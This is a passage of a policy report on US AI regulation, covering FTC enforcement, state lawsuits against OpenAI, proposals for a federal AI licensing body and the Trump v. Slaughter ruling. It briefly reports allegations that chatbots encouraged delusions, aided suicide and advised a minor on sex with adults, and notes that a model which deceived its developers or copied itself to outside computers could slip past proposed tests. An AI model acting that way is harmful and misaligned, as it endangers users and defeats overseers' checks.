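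Jung expects the process to take several years. The FTC's recent rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took a little over two years, from December 2021 to February 2024, even though few people defend impersonation. During that time, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The FTC Act also does not cover banks, some other businesses, or most genuine nonprofits. ICLE thinks AI providers rarely qualify for the nonprofit exemption, but it could still apply to an organization such as the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that publishes models for anyone to download.

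### The FTC's record on AI

The commission has investigated AI companies under Presidents Biden and Trump. The table lists its main inquiries and a set of September 2024 cases it called Operation AI Comply.

| Matter | Began | What the FTC did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI inquiry | July 2023 | Sent a 20-page demand about false statements concerning real people and about data security | No announced result |
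| AI partnerships study | January 2024 | Sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Staff report in January 2025 |
| Operation AI Comply | September 2024 | Brought cases over deceptive AI products and claims, including against DoNotPay and Rytr | DoNotPay order in force; Rytr order set aside in December 2025 |
| Companion chatbots study | September 2025 | Sent Section 6(b) orders to seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children | Still collecting documents in April 2026 |

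The partnerships study examined the deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied money and computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers and make it costly for the AI developers to switch suppliers. They also found that the cloud companies could gain access to their partners' sensitive technical and business information. The study took about a year and covered competition, not the dangers of the models.

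The chatbot study comes closer to model-level risk because the FTC asked how companies test and monitor their products for harm to children. A chatbot that becomes too intimate with a lonely teenager can cause harm even if no third party misuses it. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the questions also covered data handling and how the companies make money. Ferguson said in April 2026 that he wanted the study to guide "prudent enforcement" by helping the commission understand the technology before bringing major cases.

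Most of the completed cases concerned simpler deceptions. DoNotPay had advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer, and the FTC later sued Air AI over claims about its automated customer service. These cases protect buyers and suit an agency that has policed advertising for decades.

### Rytr and tools that people could misuse

The FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, bears directly on frontier models. One of the assistant's features drafted product reviews. A user who typed in a few words could get a detailed review full of claims the user had never made. According to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the FTC alleged that some users posted thousands of these reviews, misleading shoppers and taking business from honest competitors.

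The commission argued that the service was unfair. It also invoked an old doctrine against companies that equip others to commit fraud, arguing that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. Rytr settled without admitting liability, and the order, which became final in December 2024, banned it from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented, objecting to treating a tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud.

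In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its orders and try to undo those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Meador set the Rytr order aside. Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that they found the original complaint legally inadequate on both theories. In their view, a technology with lawful uses does not become illegal just because people could misuse it, and the commission needs evidence of fraud or real harm to consumers before it bans a whole type of product.

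This argument makes a good deal of sense. People who have used a product often want help writing an honest review, and the FTC's order barred Rytr from helping them. If possible misuse were enough to justify an order, the FTC could act against the maker of nearly any word processor.

This reasoning is much harder to accept when the possible misuse is an engineered virus. A general-purpose model has far more lawful uses than a review generator, so a developer could cite Rytr in its defense even if its own tests had shown that the model gave dangerous help. The FTC could respond with the Qchex case, in which the court held Neovi, the company that ran Qchex, responsible for what its users did. But Neovi had kept operating after years of evident fraud. Together, the two cases suggest that the commission could act once misuse had become common. That may be soon enough for fake reviews and forged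 checks, but it could be too late for an engineered virus.

The administration's instruction also covers investigations begun under President Biden, including the 2023 inquiry into OpenAI. The FTC has not said whether that inquiry is still open.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida filed a similar suit. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

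The FTC could bring this sort of deception claim under Section 5, but states often have stronger remedies. Their consumer laws commonly allow civil penalties for a first violation, without requiring an earlier order or rule. Colorado's revised AI act, for instance, carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation from January 2027.

The commission has been more hesitant about such claims. In January 2025, just before Trump took office, it referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. Ferguson dissented, saying that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. Neither agency has published the complaint, so his objection is hard to judge. But Moriarty, a former adviser to the FTC's previous chair, notes that several states later sued Snap for claiming that the chatbot was safe for children. The states alleged that the chatbot had given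 advice on hiding alcohol from parents and on how a 13-year-old could have sex with an adult.

The OpenAI suits suggest that consumer law can cover some of the ways a model tends to behave, at least when they harm its users. Similar suits would be much harder to bring for someone attacked by a stranger who had help from ChatGPT, because the victim may never have seen OpenAI's safety claims.

### A chairman who does not want the job

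At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on April 15, 2026, Ferguson said that the FTC should "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", because current law does not allow it and the president does not want it. He said the commission would pursue people who use AI for fraud and companies that lie about what their AI can do, but would not target AI itself. He argued that only Congress should "set the rules for the road".

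He also gave an economic reason. Under President Biden, FTC staff had worked on a rule about AI and algorithmic pricing, which the commission never published. Ferguson told Cruz that a preliminary analysis had found "staggering" compliance costs, and Cruz cited reports of more than $65 billion over ten years. Without the draft rule or the analysis, outsiders can't tell what that spending would have achieved. The figure is a reason to be careful about broad rules for every business that uses AI, but it is little help in estimating what it would cost a few frontier developers to test their models.

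Ferguson refused a general regulatory role for the FTC, but he promised that it would enforce whatever Congress gave it. He welcomed specific statutes because they make violations easier to prove. In the same hearing, he called for a federal privacy law because Section 5 was not written for the modern data economy. At the time, he was one of only two commissioners in the agency's five seats, after the dismissals that led to *Trump v. Slaughter*. Both agencies that Ediberto Román compared in 2024 have now declined to act as a general regulator of AI.

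### The proposed statement on accuracy

The White House has nonetheless given the FTC a part in AI policy. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, which led to the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws, also gave the commission 90 days to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

The FTC missed the March deadline. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to propose the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. It tells companies how the commission reads the law but creates no new duties.

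AI companies promote their products as accurate, as when xAI calls its Grok chatbot "truth-seeking", so customers expect the best answer the system can give. The FTC argues that a developer breaks this implied promise if it secretly trains the system to serve an ideological aim instead. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology would not count. A developer could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure would have to be prominent and lasting, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

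The commission then applied this theory to Colorado, which had replaced its original AI act with a narrower one in May. The FTC suggested that a developer might distort accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination under the state's law. If the developer did so secretly, complying with Colorado law would be no defense in a federal deception case, and federal law would override any state law that required deception. In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

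Support was often qualified. ICLE agreed that the FTC Act applies to AI companies and that a uniform national policy might serve consumers better than many state laws, but it asked for substantial revision. It argued that a chatbot's answers are protected speech and that the major developers already warn customers about errors. OpenAI, for example, states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Arnold & Porter expected some companies to welcome a federal argument against state rules, though they would also face new uncertainty about which disclosures were sufficient.

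Critics held a range of political views. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's joint *Comments* (2026) raised free speech objections and warned that vague terms would invite political pressure on developers. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño's *Public Comment* (2026) for the libertarian Cato Institute argued that replacing many regulators with one does not help if the result still burdens innovation and expression.

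In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputed the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The objection is sound in at least some cases. If a hiring tool has learned from managers who overlooked good female candidates, correcting its bias should help it predict who will do the job well.

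The preemption argument is the weakest part of the proposal. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) objected that only Congress can displace state AI laws and that obeying them deceives nobody. Jung had written in February that courts presume against preemption and that the FTC would need a formal rule, which would cause delay. Moriarty found a problem in the proposal itself. If disclosure cures the deception, a company can obey both Colorado law and the FTC by telling its customers what it has done. The two then don't directly conflict, so the commission has to argue that state law obstructs the purposes of federal law. Ferguson had called that doctrine "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

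The public comment period closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and it is unclear whether the commission has since adopted a final version.

Moriarty thinks the proposal could eventually lead to more federal oversight of AI companies, whatever its purpose. If advertising can imply that a chatbot is free of ideology, it can also imply that the chatbot keeps personal data secure or does not favor paying advertisers in its recommendations. A later commission could go further and argue that customers expect a developer to have tested its model for dangerous abilities. It would have to prove that reasonable consumers believed this and that the belief affected their choices. The theory still would not cover a model the developer never offered to anyone.

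## The arguments for and against a new AI regulator

The Justice Department and the FTC have both declined to be the general regulator of AI, but Congress could create an agency for the job. *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists more than 20 works that propose or discuss a new federal regulator for digital technology, the earliest from 1991. In one of them, from 2016, Andrew Tutt, then a Justice Department attorney, proposed an "FDA for Algorithms" that could keep an algorithm off the market until trials had shown it to be safe and effective. He expected criminal law and private lawsuits to be inadequate for the problems algorithms would cause.

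Some people who call for a new agency want a commission that licenses powerful models, while others want a regulator for the whole digital economy, an office inside an existing department, or a body that only advises and coordinates.

### Four kinds of new body

A licensing commission would decide who may build or release the most powerful models. Sam Altman proposed one at the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023, in answer to a question from Senator John Kennedy. According to the transcript from Lima-Strong, Altman said he would form an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Under his plan, a model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results.

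Altman was sometimes more cautious. The Washington Times (2023) quotes him saying the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency. He wanted one for much more powerful systems, and suggested the ability to help create new biological agents as a good threshold.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, published their own framework that September. According to Blumenthal's office, companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a developer would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.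 This framework is much broader than Altman's plan because it also covers facial recognition systems, which can be risky without being near the frontier.

A general digital regulator would oversee social media, search engines and online markets as well as AI. Two days after Altman testified, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced a bill to create one, revised to deal more explicitly with AI, according to Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023). Their Digital Platform Commission would write rules, investigate companies and impose fines. Senator Bennet's office (2024) says it could also designate platforms as "systemically important" and require audits of their algorithms. In a letter to the Senate majority leader, Bennet (2023) compared the commission to the agencies that regulate broadcasting and the stock market.

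Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a rival bill in July 2023 that would create a digital regulator and require licenses. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains that only "dominant" platforms that passed certain thresholds for users and sales, including providers of generative AI, would need a license. Their executives would have to certify every year that their companies were obeying rules such as those on privacy, competition and discrimination.

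Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues instead proposed an office inside a department, in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Senate, 2024). They introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no realistic chance of passing. But it is the most detailed of these proposals, and it shows how pre-release review of models might work.

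The bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and equally large models designed for fields such as biology or hacking. It would design a test of whether a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and the developer would run the test and submit the results. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. It could block the model's release if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. It would have to explain its decision, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

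The review would apply only when a developer wanted to give outsiders access. A company that kept a dangerous model on its own servers would not need the office's approval, though other parts of the bill called for standards to protect such models from theft.

Finally, a coordinating body would advise other agencies without regulating anyone. In 2014, the legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to advise federal and state officials on robotics and AI. Guha and colleagues suggest a similar office for AI experts in the executive branch, inspired by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force also coordinates policy. A body like this is quick to set up and could tell the FTC what a new model can do, but it could not make a developer hand the model over for testing.

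### The case for a new body

Supporters of a new regulator usually argue that AI poses risks throughout the economy, that existing agencies lack the staff and mandate to deal with them, and that one body should be accountable for the results.

AI's risks span the economy. Guha and colleagues list eight federal agencies that already regulate some use of AI, in medical devices, housing, lending, consumer products, advertising, cars, hiring and investment advice, and they say the list is incomplete. The same general-purpose model may be used in all eight fields, but none of those agencies is responsible for checking before release whether it can also help someone make a virus.

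But this argument supports creating a body that tests models, but not moving the eight agencies' work into it. A bank regulator, for example, is well placed to notice when a bank turns down loan applicants because of their race.

The complaint about staff and mandate came up repeatedly at State of the Net, a technology policy conference, on February 9, 2026. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), called the government "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and said this was partly deliberate. Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) reports that he and other panelists thought the FCC or the FTC might be able to do the job, but an agency focused on the digital economy would protect consumers better. Chris Lewis, who runs the advocacy group Public Knowledge, said states had stepped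 in because the federal government had left a void.

The argument about the mandate is strong, because no existing agency has a legal duty to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The argument about staff is weaker, because a new agency would have to hire from the same small pool of experts. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates went into public service in 2022. Recruiting CAISI's testers would not increase the number of testers in government.

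Congress can help a new regulator recruit specialists by paying more. S. 5616 would have let its proposed office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, and would have required eight other agencies to lend it staff for at least a year. Fifty specialists might be enough to review a few frontier developers, but not to regulate the digital economy. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

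Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, and Bill Baer, a former head of the Antitrust Division, are among those who want a regulator to hold AI companies accountable. In *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), a Brookings Institution reply to the White House's March 2026 recommendations, they argue that a handful of executives, who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders, are making decisions about AI that affect everyone. They want an expert federal agency to set rules for the companies' conduct, as earlier agencies did for railroads and atomic power.

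Wheeler and Baer regard this concentration of power as a more immediate danger than machines escaping human control, so much of their program concerns competition, such as fair access to models and computing power. An agency built to their plan might do that work well but employ no one who could tell whether a model helps people make weapons.

Mark MacCarthy gives another reason for a single digital agency in a 2023 book from the Brookings Institution's press. Competition, privacy and free speech sometimes conflict, and he thinks one regulator should balance them. Guha and colleagues describe a similar conflict, between privacy and fairness. To check whether an algorithm is biased against a racial group, an agency needs data on race, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. When President Biden told agencies to assess whether their programs treated people equitably, 21 of 25 reported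 problems with data. Guha and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than MacCarthy, that lawmakers shouldn't promise to achieve all these goals at once. A single agency could settle such conflicts faster than several could, but Congress would still have to tell it which goals matter most.

A single regulator would also make it easier to hold the government responsible. If a dangerous model reached the public today, CAISI could correctly say that it had no power to stop the release, and the FTC could correctly say that it had no laboratory. The head of an AI regulator could not give either excuse to a Senate committee. But if this one agency had weak leaders or too little money, there might be no other agency to do the work. Blumenthal and Hawley's idea of letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules would reduce that danger.

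### Objections and replies

The main practical objection to a new AI regulator is that existing agencies already know their industries. The White House framework therefore asks Congress to leave AI applications to regulators with "subject matter expertise", and the free-market R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses that advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has reviewed AI in medical devices since 1995 and cleared a record 295 AI-enabled devices in 2025, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). A new agency would take years to learn as much about medical uses of AI, such as reading X-rays.

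Supporters can accept all of this and still want a new body for frontier models, since a model that can attack power grids belongs to no particular industry. The White House framework implicitly recognizes this problem by recommending that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers. But it doesn't propose binding rules for developers, and it opposes any state regulation of AI development. If Congress followed this advice, sector regulators would oversee the uses of AI, but no state or federal body would have a clear mandate to regulate how companies build it.

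DHInsights says the White House framework would give agencies such as the FDA and FTC more work without new legal powers or dedicated funding. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, created an Office of AI Transparency inside an existing state department, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework to Govern AI* (2026).

Critics also say a new agency would take too long to build. Guha and colleagues think a "superregulator" would have to either coordinate with all the agencies that now regulate AI or absorb their powers, and that either would be enormously complex. They find the record of similar reorganizations uninspiring, and quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who compared presidents' enthusiasm for reorganizing the government to the public's enthusiasm for fad diets. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said she did not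 want work on a new agency to delay action against harms that existing regulators could already deal with.

Absorbing eight agencies' powers would be difficult, which is a good reason not to create a superregulator, but a body limited to frontier models would not need to absorb them. S. 5616 gave its office 180 days to open and a year to write its standards. That may be optimistic, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, about three months after President Ford signed the law creating it. It started quickly because it inherited staff from an older agency, and an AI regulator could inherit CAISI's staff in the same way. Existing agencies could keep enforcing current law in the meantime. More than three years have passed since Altman's testimony, so even an agency that took three years to build could be open by now if work had begun then.

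A stronger objection is that companies could capture the agency, so that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Requiring a license could itself help large companies by keeping out competitors that can't afford to apply. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $1.1 billion, and note that the drug industry is known for limited competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that licensing could hinder safety research by people with few resources.

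The 2023 hearing gave some reason for suspicion. Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him and also wanted a new agency, warned that rules could keep out small companies while doing little for safety.

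Altman had raised a similar concern just before Marcus spoke. He said the pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and rules should not slow start-ups or independent researchers. A high threshold would achieve much of this, because a company that trains only small models would never need a license. But it would not help start-ups that want to compete at the frontier, which are the competitors the leading companies have most reason to fear.

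How Congress funds a new AI regulator also matters. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites an estimate that fees from applicants pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports on whether it met its deadlines. An AI regulator could avoid depending on industry fees if Congress funded it from taxes, but it would then depend on the annual budget.

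Existing agencies can also be captured, but a narrow agency for frontier AI, though the easiest to build, may be the easiest to capture. The FTC deals with thousands of companies in many industries, while a frontier AI regulator would deal with the same few every week, and its staff might hope to work for them at several times their government salaries. Outside audits, published decisions and limits on taking jobs in the industry would help, but staff would still be tempted to favor the companies they regulate.

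### What the agency would regulate

It is also hard to say where an AI regulator's authority should begin. A drug company comes under the FDA's control when it wants to market a drug, but AI has no equally clear starting point. The AI Now Institute points out that Walmart would be an AI company if the market included every company that develops AI for its own use.

Several proposed definitions have obvious gaps. The Warren–Graham bill used company size. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can launch a transformative model before it has enough users to need a license. S. 5616 used computing power, which officials can measure before training ends. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Altman preferred to use dangerous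 capabilities, which are closer to the real concern, but a developer may not know that its model has them until after training it.

A law could combine these definitions, using computing power to determine which developers must run tests and the test results to determine which models need a full review. Its coverage would also need to be updated as the technology changes. Under S. 5616, the commerce secretary would have recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, but they would have taken effect only if Congress passed them. Senator Bennet's office describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the commission could expand or restrict its own jurisdiction over a platform.

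A court might strike down a decision by Bennet's commission to take on a new kind of AI system. The AI Now Institute explains that the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to extend their powers. In 2022 the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. AI Now advises Congress to state explicitly that the agency may interpret the law's unclear terms, though a court could still object that Congress had given away too much of its own power.

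Even supporters of a new agency find it hard to limit its responsibilities. At the State of the Net panel, the proposal for a narrow body of experts on the digital economy soon expanded to include universal internet access.

Koonin raises a more basic objection in a paper on the Hoover Institution's website. He argues that regulating the uses of AI is feasible, but regulating the development of more capable models is a different task. Dozens of countries do this work, much of the knowledge is public, and no government can decide on its own what capabilities will exist. This is true, and an American license would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a dangerous model. But it could prevent or delay a release by an American company, which matters as long as American companies build the most capable models. The objection also applies to any American agency, new or existing.

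A regulator might also control models when the problem has another source. Guha and colleagues call this "regulatory mismatch", and their main example is biological weapons. They compared ChatGPT's answers about how to cause a pandemic with information they found on Wikipedia, and the pointers were substantially similar. If chatbots add little to what is already public, they argue, the government might do better to regulate laboratories and suppliers of dangerous materials.

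Their comparison used the chatbots of 2023, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. But they are right that a regulator should ask how much a model adds to the danger. S. 5616 would have required its proposed office to estimate a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create a threat without a frontier model, and then test whether the model increased that risk. One way to test this is to give two groups of volunteers the same harmless laboratory problem, let only one group use the model, and compare their results. Better control of laboratories would be worthwhile either way, but it would do nothing about hacking.

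### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

People on both sides of the debate compare AI with drugs, nuclear power and aviation. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any model reached 100 million people. Senator Graham compared licensing an AI model to licensing a nuclear power plant, and Altman called a similar comparison by Senator Welch "a great analogy". The table compares the three agencies that regulate these technologies.

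| Agency | What it can measure | How Congress built it | A major failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Whether a drug helps or harms patients with a particular illness | Power over false labels in 1906, proof of safety before sale in 1938, proof of effectiveness in 1962 | It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999; the maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes |
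| NRC | Temperature, pressure, radiation and the likely failure rate of equipment | Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, separate safety regulator in 1975 | A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Strength of the aircraft, performance in test flights and the likely failure rate of parts | Federal certification of aircraft from 1926, separate agency in 1958 | Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people |

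All three agencies test a product against a known purpose. A blood pressure drug should lower blood pressure, and an airliner should stay in the air if an engine fails. Guha and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single task, so a regulator can't easily define what it means for one to work safely. The comparison with these agencies works better for specific dangers. A test can help show whether a model can guide a beginner through an attack on a water utility, and S. 5616 limited its office to dangers of roughly this kind. The bill would not have let the office require tests for other risks, so a model that deceived its developers might have passed.

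Models also change more often than drugs. A pill contains the same chemical ten years after approval, but a developer may update a model many times a year, and an update can introduce new dangers. The FDA has started to deal with this in medical devices by approving some future changes along with the original product. Slow reviews are another difficulty. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to about 10 months for standard applications, but researchers found that the agency was relying on less evidence. A frontier developer might replace its model more than once in 10 months.

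The decades in the table mostly reflect how long Congress waited to act rather than how long an agency takes to build. Lawmakers required safety tests for drugs after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people in 1937, and created a separate aviation agency two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. If Congress treats AI the same way, it will probably create the new regulator after a disaster.

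An AI regulator in the Commerce Department could face the same conflict as the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the NRC. The commission had to promote nuclear power as well as make it safe, and critics thought it usually put promotion first, so Congress split the two jobs. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and CAISI's new official name begins with "Center for Advancing Innovation". Even with staff, laboratories and legal powers, an office there could be under pressure to approve an American model quickly.

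However, separation did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake without serious consequences. The warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. An AI regulator that collected reports of near misses would also need people to read them and tell other developers.

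The NRC's critics say it later became too cautious. It approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed. People blame a safety regulator for accidents but seldom for useful products that never appear, so it has an incentive to be too cautious. An AI regulator would have the same incentive, and could delay models that help doctors or find software flaws before attackers do.

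The FAA's failure is probably the most relevant to AI. Shreves, in *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem*, notes that the agency delegated safety evaluations of the 737 MAX to Boeing's engineers, and compares this to AI companies evaluating their own models. The plane's crashes involved software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know.

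The FAA had reasons to delegate to Boeing, which had more engineers and knew its aircraft better. A frontier developer has the same advantages over the government. S. 5616 would have had developers test their own models. Its office could have demanded more information, but the review procedure did not require government staff to repeat the tests. With 50 specialists and 90 days for each review, the office would have been tempted to accept the developers' results without checking them.

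## Whether any agency can be independent of the president

A regulator can be too close to the president as well as to the companies it regulates. Román preferred the Justice Department partly because it would follow the president's AI policy, while the FTC might not. Many supporters of a new AI commission hoped to make it independent of the president so that it would not have to follow that policy. Both arguments lost their legal basis on June 29, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

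### What makes an agency independent

Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* defines an independent agency as one whose leaders are protected by statute from being removed by the president for political reasons. Under this for-cause removal protection, the president may dismiss an official only for specified failings, such as neglecting the job.

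Congress often adds other safeguards. Long, staggered terms leave a new president with officials whom a predecessor chose. A limit on members from one party keeps the president's party from filling every seat. Funding an agency outside the annual budget makes it harder for politicians to punish it with cuts. The power to bring its own lawsuits also protects an agency, because an attorney general who decides whether it may sue can stop a case without firing anyone.

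| Safeguard | FTC, by statute | FTC since June 2026 | Justice Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Yes, for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | No | None for the attorney general |
| Fixed terms | Seven years, staggered | Still in the statute, but the president can end a term early | None for the attorney general |
| Party balance | At most three of five commissioners from one party | Still in the statute, but the president can leave seats empty | None |
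| Own funding | No, Congress sets its budget each year | No change | No, Congress sets its budget each year |
| Control of litigation | Brings most civil suits itself, but must first offer many penalty cases to the Justice Department | No change | Runs its own cases and many other agencies' cases, under the president |

The FTC was never fully independent. Weil's *Same as the Old Boss* points out that the president already chose the FTC's chairman, who controls much of what the agency does. After the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, most presidents by custom kept some distance from the Justice Department's individual prosecutions, but no statute required it. The main exception was the independent counsel law, which expired in 1999. Under it, judges appointed prosecutors to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could dismiss those prosecutors only for good cause.

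### The fired commissioners

President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025 he fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the other Democratic commissioner. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement because the Supreme Court had decided almost the same case 90 years earlier.

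That case concerned William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner whom President Franklin Roosevelt fired in 1933. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It held that the FTC mostly helped Congress by filling in the details of a law, and helped the courts by hearing cases, and so did not use the president's executive power. Congress could therefore protect the commissioners from removal, and it later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

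In 2026 the Court overruled that decision, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officers to help carry out the laws and can be responsible for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 decision about a postmaster in Oregon. He noted that the FTC now writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. Earlier decisions had treated each of these as executive power, so the president had to be able to fire the people who used it.

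Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built much of the government on the 1935 decision. She warned that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can get around a party limit by firing every commissioner from the other party, as happened at the FTC, and can cut short any fixed term.

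The ruling directly concerned only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects it to cover the leaders of other commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose removal protections are now vulnerable.

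### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve separately in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as the FTC case. By five votes to four, it upheld the rule that the president can remove the Fed's governors only for cause. Governors serve 14-year terms, and Congress does not control the Fed's budget. Trump had tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Court let her stay in office during her lawsuit because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond.

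Roberts relied on history, starting with the founders' fear that politicians would manipulate the currency. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and a second in 1816, and mostly private shareholders chose the directors of both. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as continuing this solution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

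The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may now look for a similar precedent from the founding era before they allow any other exception. An AI regulator would have trouble finding one, because the government did not begin to inspect steamboats, an early example of a dangerous private technology, until 1838. So if Congress copied the Federal Reserve's structure for an agency that licensed AI models, the removal protection would probably fail in court.

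### What is left of the choice

Independence is no longer a good legal reason to choose the FTC over the Justice Department, or a good reason to avoid the commission for fear that it might defy the president. Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026) quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who wrote that a president can now realistically threaten to dismiss a commissioner over a particular case. The choice between the two agencies now depends mainly on their legal powers.

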